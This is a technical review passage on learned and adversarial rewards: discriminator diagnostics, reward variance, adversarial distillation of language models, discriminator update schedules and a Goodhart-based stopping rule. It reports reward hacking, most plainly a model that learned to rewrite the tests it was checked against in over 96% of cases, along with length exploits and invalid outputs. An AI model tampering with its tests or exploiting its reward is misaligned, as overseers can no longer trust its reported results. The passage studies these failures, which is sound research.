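Even a poor graph did not always predict failure in the paper's results. The independent flows had a poor graph on HalfCheetah, yet their agents reached 64% of expert performance on that robot, though they failed almost entirely on the other four.

### Scoring every trajectory with one estimator

The BC graph can also mislead because each of its points comes from a different estimator. In this invented example, three successive estimators score three trajectories:

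| | Poor trajectory | Middling trajectory | Good trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimator | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| Second estimator | 3 | **2** | 1 |
| Third estimator | 5 | 4 | **3** |

The BC graph plots only the bold scores, which rise from 1 to 3. But every estimator gives worse behaviour a higher score, and an agent trains on one estimator at a time. The free constant $C$ could cause such a pattern, because it can differ between estimators without changing how well either fits.

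Freund and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional version that would expose this. They took the first of their 375 estimators and every 25th one after it, and used each to score all the trajectories. The BC graph is the diagonal of this plot. With coupled flows, the early estimators gave an incentive to go beyond expert level, but the late ones did not.

That error in the early estimators is probably harmless, since an agent near expert level no longer trains on them. The scores just off the diagonal matter more, because an agent at stage 100 can improve only if the estimator from that stage gives slightly better trajectories a higher score. Freund and colleagues do not explain why RegularNet failed, and a misleading diagonal is only one possible cause.

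### A perfect order within a narrow range

Klask is a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL to play it in simulation. To examine the discriminator, they took expert states, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recomputed the logit.

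The logit fell steadily as the distance grew. Its Spearman correlation with distance, which compares only the order of two lists, was −1.0, the strongest possible. The discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball, but the agent played badly, drifting to the centre of the board and waiting there.

The logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, so the discriminator's output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. GAIL's usual formula turns this into a reward that ranges from 0.69 far from the ball to 0.74 next to it. An agent that stays far from the ball still gets 94% of the reward for staying next to it.

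One possible cause is a rule meant to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy. Sohm and colleagues froze the discriminator whenever it classified more than 75% of the agent's samples correctly. Its loss stayed around 0.68, barely below the 0.693 it would get by outputting 0.5 for every sample, and its accuracy was 55–60%. These would be good signs if the agent played like the expert. Here, the rule may just have kept the discriminator weak, but they do not report a run without it.

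Another cause they suspect is that the discriminator told the agent and the expert apart by the size of their actions alone, much as other discriminators used the colour of a gripper. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, but the agent could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The distance test could not detect a reliance on action size because it never changed the action.

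If action size completely separated the agent's steps from the expert's, a simple speed threshold would classify nearly every step correctly. The reported accuracy makes that unlikely, though differences in action size may still have played a part at some point in training. Sohm and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. Retraining with the agent limited to the expert's speed would be an obvious next test.

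The scores are also weaker evidence than the agent's behaviour that it played badly. Sohm and colleagues cite a goals ratio of 1.14 when GAIL's agent played against itself, compared with 1.05 for a cloned policy, but any policy playing itself should score about as often as it concedes, however good it is. When the two played each other, the ratio was 1.36, apparently in favour of GAIL's agent, which could move its peg much faster. The comparison used one trained policy per method, so it may not hold for other runs.

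### Why a nearly flat reward slows learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank behaviour correctly and still teach poorly. The paper studies language models, but its analysis extends to any policy that chooses among outputs with a softmax, a function that turns a number for each option into a probability.

Their accuracy measure is the share of output pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. They contrast it with reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the outputs the policy actually produces:

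$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent outputs of the policy. The theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3},$$

with the variance measured at the start of training. This holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues show that it also prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

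Two outputs are enough to see the effect. Let the policy choose the better output with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two rewards. The slope of the expected reward and the reward variance are

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

If $\theta$ changes at a rate equal to the slope, one can work out how long the policy takes to choose the better output 90% of the time:

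| Starting probability of the better output | Difference in reward | Variance | Slope at the start | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 1,328 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,026 |

The reward ranks the two outputs correctly in every row. In the second row, learning is slow because the rewards are almost equal. In the third, the rewards differ a lot, but the policy almost never produces the better output.

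Neither a rank correlation nor an ordinary correlation would reveal the problem in the second row. An ordinary correlation divides by the standard deviation of the learned return, so shrinking every reward a hundredfold leaves the correlation unchanged.

Multiplying the rewards by 100 would make the second row identical to the first. But in practice an algorithm estimates the slope from a limited number of samples, and scaling up the reward also scales up the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling did not change their results. Many policy-training algorithms also rescale their updates, as TAD did with its returns. The narrow range in Klask may therefore matter less than how large the effect of ball distance on the reward is compared with other effects.

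### An accurate reward that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate, high-quality reward model as the true reward. They compressed that model's scores so that outputs scored closer together but kept exactly the same ranking. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they compared this compressed version with five reward models trained in the usual way.

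The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The other five rewards ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the model's own outputs correctly, but they had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, and training on them raised the true reward much faster than training on the compressed reward. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards even worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

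After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The comparison covered only a few rewards, including one that the researchers had deliberately made both accurate and flat, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

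High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment, one publicly available reward model produced the highest variance for every language model tested and the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much as that score.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can learn better from different rewards, so a test of a reward on one agent's behaviour may not apply to another agent. Order alone matters when a system generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In that case, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice, however small the differences between scores.

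An adversarial reward also goes flat when imitation succeeds, so low variance indicates a problem only if the agent still behaves differently from the expert.

### Stuck at a middling reward

Large differences in reward do not guarantee progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can stall at a mediocre output even when it trains on the true reward. In the paper's example, one excellent output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and many bad ones have −1.

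In their model, the policy stores one number per output, and this number changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose that the policy starts with a probability of 0.001 for the excellent output, 0.2 for the mediocre one and 0.799 for the bad ones. Then $V = -0.638$. The number for the excellent output rises at a rate of 0.0016 and the number for the mediocre output at 0.288, about 176 times as fast. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output. Nearly everything it does then earns 0.8, so the reward variance is close to zero and learning slows to a crawl.

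Shang and colleagues prove that lowering the starting probability of the excellent output can make the delay arbitrarily long. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 removes the trap and speeds up learning, because the policy then moves directly to the excellent output.

This result assumes that raising the probability of one output does not directly help another. When a mediocre output and an excellent one share features, rewarding the mediocre one does not necessarily hinder learning the excellent one. A clumsy gait probably has a lot in common with running, so rewarding it may help a robot learn to run.

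### What to include in a correlation test

A test collection should contain behaviour that looks nearly right. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show what happens when an average hides such behaviour. They used Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images, to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%, and mostly failed in the rest.

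Luo and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. The figure was 85% across all failures but 54%, barely above chance, for attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were easy to recognise. After training on this reward, the success rate rose by 10 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 11.

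They explain that when training only gently favours higher reward, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 over all attempts, so wrong-drawer attempts became more common along with successes, even though successes had the higher average.

The rule needs only attempts by the policy about to be trained. These experiments used between 120 and 512 attempts, while a training run took 5,040. The rule was correct in all nine cases tested, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. This is good evidence for testing a reward on the policy's own behaviour, although it covers only two tasks and the rule requires someone to anticipate the relevant mistake and label it.

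Agreement scores are harder to compare when they are measured on different agents' behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces R4, a method that learns a reward from ratings of trajectories. The paper reports that on Cheetah-run, R4's reward agreed with the true ranking less well than three rivals' rewards (0.60 against 0.81 to 0.88), yet R4's agents earned 748 and the rivals' agents earned 464 to 502. The researchers calculated agreement on trajectories met during training, so the test may have been harder for some methods than for others. On the other two tasks they checked, the reward with the best agreement also trained the best agent.

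A small, varied collection of trajectories can still be useful. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) used 12 trajectories from a simple grid game, four each with low, medium and high returns. Rank agreement on these 12 closely matched agreement on 1,200. When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the agreement scores and 93% with them. But the score is designed not to change with rescaling, so it can't be used to detect a reward that is nearly flat.

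*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested the size of the scores instead. Its reward models used videos to rate a simulated robot arm's progress from 1 to 5. The researchers saved models at several stages of reward training and measured the average difference between their ratings and the correct ones on held-out episodes. Across three tasks, policies trained with lower-error reward models tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.83. This comparison requires correct scores on the same scale, which don't exist for an adversarial logit.

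When the reward is a logit, one can compare the gap between levels of quality with the spread within each level. If good attempts score 0.05 higher on average than middling ones, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 attempts of each kind. With a gap of 0.5, eight of each are enough. A rank test on the group averages would give both rewards a perfect score.

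## Language and music models trained against a discriminator

A robot stuck at a false peak has usually never learned the task, whereas a language model starts out as a competent writer. Over hundreds of updates, a faulty learned reward can draw the model away from good behaviour towards an exploit that scores higher. This drift appears in experiments on chatbots, maths problems and live music, and researchers have mostly tried to prevent it by updating the reward as the policy changes.

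### Learning from a teacher's texts

Companies that sell access to a language model often provide its answers but not the probabilities behind them. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a smaller student model on such answers. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), applies the adversarial loop to text. The expert is a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the demonstrations are its answers to about 200,000 user prompts.

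The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which gives a single score $D(y)$ to a whole answer $y$. For a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$ to the same prompt, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This Bradley-Terry loss, named after a standard model of paired comparisons, depends only on the difference between the two scores. The student writes eight answers to each prompt and receives their scores as rewards. The GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) algorithm then subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as TAD did with its returns.

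Training takes three passes through the data, or about 2,400 updates. In the first pass, a warm-up, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. In the other two passes, the student and the discriminator alternate, one update each.

Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o score the students' answers against reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. A student with 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. Training the student to imitate the teacher's text for all three passes gave 50.6.

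### A frozen discriminator and answers of 1,300 tokens

Chi and colleagues also compared an updated discriminator with a frozen one. They prepared the two as follows:

- For the frozen version, the student imitated the teacher for one pass and then paused. The discriminator trained for two passes on the paused student's answers. It then stopped learning, and the student trained on its scores.
- The updated version was ordinary GAD. The discriminator trained alongside the student for the warm-up pass and kept learning during the other two.

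With the frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (word fragments), while the teacher's averaged 329 on the test prompts. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps with the updated discriminator.

The result is striking, but the comparison changes two things at once. Besides being frozen, the frozen discriminator had trained for two passes on the answers of a single, unchanging student, while GAD's own discriminator had trained for only one pass on the answers of a student that was improving. The frozen discriminator may therefore have been more overfitted before the student trained on it. Freezing GAD's own discriminator at the end of its warm-up would separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the different earlier training.

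As in the toy task with X and Y, even a perfectly estimated density ratio misleads a policy once it is frozen. In an invented example, answer length is the only thing that distinguishes the teacher from the student. The teacher's answers average 330 tokens and the student's 320, which is close to the real averages for the teacher and for students trained by imitation alone. If both lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the log density ratio for an answer of length $x$ is

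$$\frac{(x-320)^2 - (x-330)^2}{2 \times 100^2} = 0.001\,(x - 325).$$

The reward rises by 0.001 per token, without limit. An answer of 1,300 tokens earns 0.975, which is more than any answer the teacher would plausibly write would earn. Both models are extremely unlikely to write an answer that long, but the teacher is slightly more likely to, and the ratio reflects only that difference. If length is the main difference between the eight answers, GRPO's rescaling makes even this small slope produce a full-strength update.

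If the discriminator is kept up to date, the slope of the reward reverses as soon as the student overshoots. When the student's average reaches 400 tokens, the log ratio for an answer of $x$ tokens becomes $-0.007\,(x - 365)$, so a 1,300-token answer gets a reward of −6.5.

This reward is out of date rather than overfitted to particular demonstrations. Chi and colleagues do not report which features their frozen discriminator rewarded, so either fault could explain the long answers. Stopping the student's training before step 300 might have prevented them in either case, but stopping early would not help a robot that is stuck on the ground.

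Updating the discriminator did not completely stop answers from getting longer. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after GAD, a third more than the teacher. On Dolly, a set of prompts from outside the training data, it averaged 263 tokens against the teacher's 149. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to evaluate by its GPT-4o score, provided that its answers were of acceptable length. This rule would hide any milder drift.

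### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's batches

A discriminator that is updated during training sees only the student's latest answers, so once the student stops making a mistake, the discriminator is no longer trained to penalise it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The student still learns only from fresh answers.

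Let $\tau$ be the teacher's distribution of answers to a prompt, $\pi$ the current student's and $h$ the distribution of older answers in the store. The discriminator's negative examples then come from the mixture

$$q = (1-\rho)\,\pi + \rho\, h,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of old comparisons. With $r$ for the discriminator's score, the loss is the same as in GAD, written as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r(y_S) - r(y_T)}\big)\big], \qquad y_T \sim \tau,\; y_S \sim q.$$

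Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible score is again a log density ratio, now with the mixture in place of the current policy's data:

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ can differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. The proof looks at two answers $i$ and $j$ at a time. If $d = r_i - r_j$, their contribution to the loss is

$$\tau_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau_j q_i \log(1+e^{d}).$$

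Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^d = \tau_i q_j / (\tau_j q_i)$, so $d$ is the difference between the two log ratios. The same scores satisfy this condition for every pair, so they minimise the whole loss. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, each with nonzero probability under both $\tau$ and $q$, and a discriminator that can represent any scores.

The paper's example has two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%, the same numbers as in the toy task with X and Y. With fresh answers only, the score gap between A and B is $\log 16 = 2.77$. If the older answers were half A and half B, and make up half the batch, the mixture contains 35% A and 65% B. The gap falls to

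$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} = 2.01.$$

A still scores higher, but the reward reacts less to the student's latest state. With only two kinds of answer, this would not change the student's update, because GRPO divides by the spread and a gap of 2.01 has the same effect as one of 2.77. A third kind of answer shows how old comparisons can make a difference. In the following invented case, the student has recently stopped making false statements and begun refusing to answer instead:

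| | Correct answer | False statement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Current student | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Older answers | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Score, fresh answers only | 0.59 | 1.61 | −2.28 |
| Score, half older answers | 0.59 | −1.41 | −1.77 |

When the discriminator is trained only on the student's latest answers, the false statement gets the highest score, because the student now makes such statements less often than the teacher does. This score is correct for a density ratio, but it encourages the student to start making such statements again. When the batch also includes older answers, the correct answer scores highest.

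Old answers also introduce an error. In the two-answer example, once the student gives A 80% of the time, it matches the teacher and the score gap should be zero. If the older answers are still half A, the gap is 0.77, and the reward pushes the student beyond the teacher's rate. The store covers only about the last 16 of 748 adversarial updates, so its answers should not lag far behind the student's current ones. Ma and colleagues prove that mixing makes the reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than it adds systematic error, but they did not measure whether this condition holds.

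They tested the method on two student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-5 Chat's answers and three random seeds for each. Three other language models scored the results on four sets of prompts. Averaged over the sets, the students scored between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points higher than with GAD, for the same amount of discriminator training. All 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set showed a gain, but these results are not independent because they share prompts and trained models.

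The discriminator was also more stable when the batch included old answers. Just before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's fresh one. In GAD, this accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, meaning the discriminator usually scored the student's answer higher at those points. With old answers in the batch, this happened once. The counts come from one run of each method, and each discriminator was trained against a different student, so they are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it.

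A perfect discriminator can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. In both runs, the discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90%, and the students still improved.

### Separating the teacher from the student is not enough

GAD's discriminator learns to compare the student's answers with the teacher's, but GRPO compares the student's answers only with one another. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a discriminator can be good at telling the teacher's answers from the student's while giving all eight student answers nearly the same score. For a given average student score, the loss is even lower when the student answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score −1 and 1, the average loss is 0.181. If both student answers score 0 instead, it falls to 0.127.

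This is the problem of low reward variance again, this time among the answers to a single prompt. Cui and colleagues tracked it through 1,500 steps of GAD on a 3-billion-parameter student. In about 8.5% of the groups of answers to the same prompt, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the spread across all groups at that step. The share was the same at the beginning, middle and end of training, so further updates did not correct it. In a smaller student, doubling the number of answers per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

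The remedy adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's sorted scores towards evenly chosen points of a normal distribution, then amplifies the larger differences before the policy update. The share of groups with nearly identical scores fell below 2%, and the student's score on the main test rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

The added term creates a spread even when the answers are equally good, so it could turn noise into reward. The higher scores suggest that the discriminator's ranking was mostly sound. However, using the term alone for one pass lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 47.5. The term helped only after a second pass or in combination with the other change.

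A much simpler discriminator also separates demonstrations from a policy's answers better than it ranks the policy's answers against each other. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, propose PARED, which scores an answer from eight named features, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A demonstration written for adults scored higher than a policy's answer in 83% of random pairs, and one written for children in 91%. When the reward was used to pick the best of 16 answers from the same policy, its pick beat a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues note that the 16 answers were often similar, which left few differences to rank them by.

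### How often to update the discriminator

Researchers have used very different schedules for updating the discriminator, partly because some worry about too few updates, which can make the reward noisy, and others worry about too many.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained language models to solve maths, medical and science problems from examples of expert reasoning. They were more concerned about too few discriminator updates than too many. Their discriminator first trained alone for 250 steps. For the next 400 rounds, it received three updates for each policy update, at twice the policy's learning rate, so its weights could move roughly six times as far per round. It also trained on stored data from the 50 most recent batches, and the algorithm clipped extreme rewards.

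In live music, the concern was a discriminator that learns too fast. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to add chords to a melody while someone plays it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward for harmony led the model to repeat a few safe chords. They therefore added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those of real songs, and rewarded the model with $-\log(1-D)$ on top of the harmony reward. The schedule has two phases:

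1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator gets one update after every five.
2. After that, it gets an update only if its average reward to the policy over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D = 1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$. In the second phase, the discriminator therefore learned only when it rated the model's chords as more likely real than not. It was updated 67 times over 1,000 policy updates, 40 times in the first phase and 27 in the second. This count understates how fast it learned, because its peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's.

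The discriminator restored much of the variety without harming the harmony:

| Training | Share of time that the melody note fits the chord | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 0.37 | 29.5 |
| With rewards, no discriminator | 0.48 | 20.8 |
| With rewards and discriminator | 0.50 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.73 | 27.9 |

Twelve experienced musicians also played with three versions. They rated the new model significantly higher for adaptation speed and their sense of control than an earlier one trained without a discriminator.

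Good results do not show that the schedules were responsible, and the ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, say little about the number of updates:

| Method | Discriminator updates | What the ablations varied |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | One per policy update, after a warm-up pass | Each warm-up, and the discriminator's size |
| Reasoning rewards | Three per policy update, after 250 steps alone | Clipping, and which answers count as positive |
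| Music accompaniment | 67 in 1,000 policy updates | Reward weights, and the discriminator's input |

The closest evidence on too little training comes from GAD. When Chi and colleagues started with a warmed-up student and an untrained discriminator, the final score was 49.0, no better than the 49.2 from imitation alone. With both warm-ups it was 50.8. Leaving out only the student's warm-up gave 49.7, which they attribute to a discriminator that could too easily pick out the student's output. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of the same size, but 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A stronger discriminator therefore doesn't always produce a better student, although the differences are small and the paper gives no spread across repeated runs.

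More adversarial training after that point seems to make little difference. When Cui and colleagues ran GAD for a second adversarial pass, the 3-billion-parameter student's score went from 48.4 to 48.5. The extra pass added updates to both the student and the discriminator, so it does not test the ratio of student updates to discriminator updates.

Fanconi and colleagues found that reward clipping was of secondary importance. On grade-school maths problems, a small model solved 58% without clipping, 58% with rewards clipped to between −5 and 5, and 52% with rewards clipped to between −10 and 10. They used three discriminator updates per policy update throughout, so they did not test whether one or ten would have been worse.

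The choice of which answers to label positive mattered far more. Fanconi and colleagues label the expert's reasoning as positive, along with any reasoning from the policy that reaches the same final answer. The negatives are the policy's other answers and expert solutions with deliberate errors. In a maths test, counting matching answers as positive raised a small model's success rate from 31% to 56%. Removing successes from the negative examples had a similar effect in the grid world described earlier. For problems with a single correct answer, though, the expert's final answer serves as an answer key, so the method uses more than the expert's style of reasoning.

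Wu and colleagues did not compare their two-phase schedule with a fixed one. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered the harmony measure from 0.50 to 0.46 and slightly reduced diversity. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lowered diversity from 26.6 to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator then memorised particular melody-chord pairs, which would be reward overfitting in the strict sense, but they did not test this on held-out songs.

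### Paying only for answers that pass a test

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct, for instance by running tests on computer code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a verifier with an updated discriminator. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), uses the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer passes}] \times D.$$

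A wrong answer gets zero reward, even if it closely resembles the expert's, while a correct answer gets more reward if the discriminator rates it as more similar to the demonstrations. The discriminator therefore needs to train only on correct answers, because its scores don't affect the reward for wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues included a task with a verifier that the model could cheat. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return unchanged a second file containing the tests. Training rewarded the solution if it passed the returned tests, so the model could earn full reward by rewriting them. When trained on the verifier alone, the model learned to rewrite the tests in more than 96% of cases. A penalty for departing from the starting model didn't prevent this. With VARL, tampering rose around step 30 but fell to 1% by the end, and the share of puzzles the model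 actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

They suggest that tampering declined because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it was common. The density ratio supports this. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained tampering, so if the student tampers in 90% of its passing answers, an ideal discriminator gives tampered answers a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and honest ones 0.9. But if the student tampers in only 1%, tampered answers score 0.91 and honest ones 0.48. Training against an ideal discriminator would then increase tampering until it reached 10% again. The student tampered less than exact imitation would have, perhaps because by then it tampered too rarely to be rewarded for it often.

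Multiplying the two rewards was important in this task. If they are added, a tampered answer earns at least 1 from the verifier, while an honest failure can earn at most 1 from the discriminator. Adding worked about as well as multiplying for fixing bugs in code, but substantially worse for the puzzles. Both versions had an updated discriminator, so updating it does not by itself explain VARL's success.

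### Exploits that survive an updated discriminator

Several other results count against relying on discriminator updates alone. When Wu and colleagues removed the hand-written rules from their music reward and kept the discriminator, the model learned to produce invalid chord sequences that still earned the remaining rewards. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output made the chords valid again. The discriminator should have been able to recognise malformed sequences easily, but its reward was only one part of the total. Under the two-phase schedule, the discriminator also stopped learning whenever the reward it gave the policy was low.

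In the reasoning experiments, the learned reward sometimes rose while the model's accuracy on new questions did not. This was more common when the discriminator scored every token than when it scored only the finished answer. On the maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% accuracy when only the finished answer was scored, 38.4% when every token was scored, and 70.1% with imitation alone. Fanconi and colleagues think that errors in the individual token scores made the reward noisier.

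They also warn that a fall in a discriminator's accuracy towards 50% is a good sign only if the policy is getting better at the task. Their published results use the saved model with the best validation accuracy, so they may not show how far performance fell later in a run. Choosing a model this way requires correct answers to check against.

Updating the discriminator can also turn a steady drift into an oscillation. Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories and first gave the discriminator the full text. The discriminator relied heavily on story length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. The earlier example with two average lengths suggests a reason. While the model's stories are too short, the reward favours longer ones until the discriminator has learned about the new lengths. By then the stories may be too long, so the reward begins to favour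 shorter ones. The swings became smaller when the discriminator instead received a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of their method but did not remove it.

Restricting what a discriminator can use doesn't rule out exploits either. Wiliński and colleagues also update PARED's reward as the policy changes, and each new fit gives half the weight to the initial comparisons, much as persistent negatives keep old answers in the batch. The reward uses only eight named features, so it is easier to inspect for shortcuts, but they caution that this restriction does not prevent over-optimisation. Their own study of answer length found a shortcut in the reward, and if length is one of the features, the policy can still exploit it.

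## When to stop training a policy on an imperfect reward

Stopping training at the right moment might have kept the student model from exploiting its frozen discriminator, but it is hard to choose that moment without seeing the true return. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that needs only the imperfect reward, or proxy, and a limit on how wrong it can be. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

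### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Write $\eta^\pi$ for a policy's occupancy measure, here with later visits discounted. To get the expected return, one multiplies each state-action pair's frequency by its reward and adds up the results:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a) = \eta^\pi \cdot R.$$

If the numbers of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$ are finite, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, in a space of $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies.

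Each reward then corresponds to the direction in this space in which its return rises fastest. This direction is found by projecting the list of rewards onto the space that contains the solid. The projection removes any part of the reward that doesn't affect how policies rank, such as the $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ terms described earlier. The angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward measures the proxy's error. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite order at 180°.

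A policy that starts inside the solid and climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where some action's probability is zero. It then slides along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. This new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, and then the true return falls while the proxy keeps rising.

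### A robot with two decisions

In an invented two-dimensional example, half of a robot's episodes start with a loose block, which it lifts with probability $x$. The other half start with a finished stack, which it touches with probability $y$. Each episode lasts one action. The true reward is 4 for lifting the block and −2 for touching the stack. The learned reward is also 4 for lifting but, by mistake, +2 for touching. Both rewards are 0 if the robot leaves the block or stack alone. Averaged over the two kinds of episode, the learned return is $2x + y$ and the true return is $2x - y$.

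The possible policies form a square. The learned reward points in the direction $(2, 1)$ and the true reward in the direction $(2, -1)$, about 53° apart. Steepest ascent from the centre passes through these points:

| | $x$ | $y$ | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Until the robot reaches the edge, it learns to lift blocks faster than it learns to touch the stack, and both returns rise. At the edge it already lifts every block, so it can raise the learned return only by touching the stack more often.

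### The stopping rule

Suppose that a training step moves the policy at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, and that the true reward is at most $\theta$ away from the proxy. The true reward could then be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from the direction of movement, so the step can lower the true return once this sum exceeds 90°. The cosine of $\varphi$ is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, divided by the largest gain possible. The condition for a possible loss is therefore

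$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin\theta\,\|M R_1\|,$$

where $R_1$ is the proxy and $MR_1$ its projection. The rule is to stop the first time this inequality holds and keep the policy $\pi_i$. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

In the example, the learned return rises by 2.24 per unit of distance towards the edge, and by 1 along the edge. With $\theta$ at 53°, the threshold is $0.8 \times 2.24 = 1.79$, so training stops at the edge with a true return of 1.25. Measuring distance in the square instead of the full occupancy space changes both sides of the inequality by the same factor. Someone who believed the learned reward was within 20° of the true one would set the threshold at 0.76, continue training to the corner and lose 0.25 of true return.

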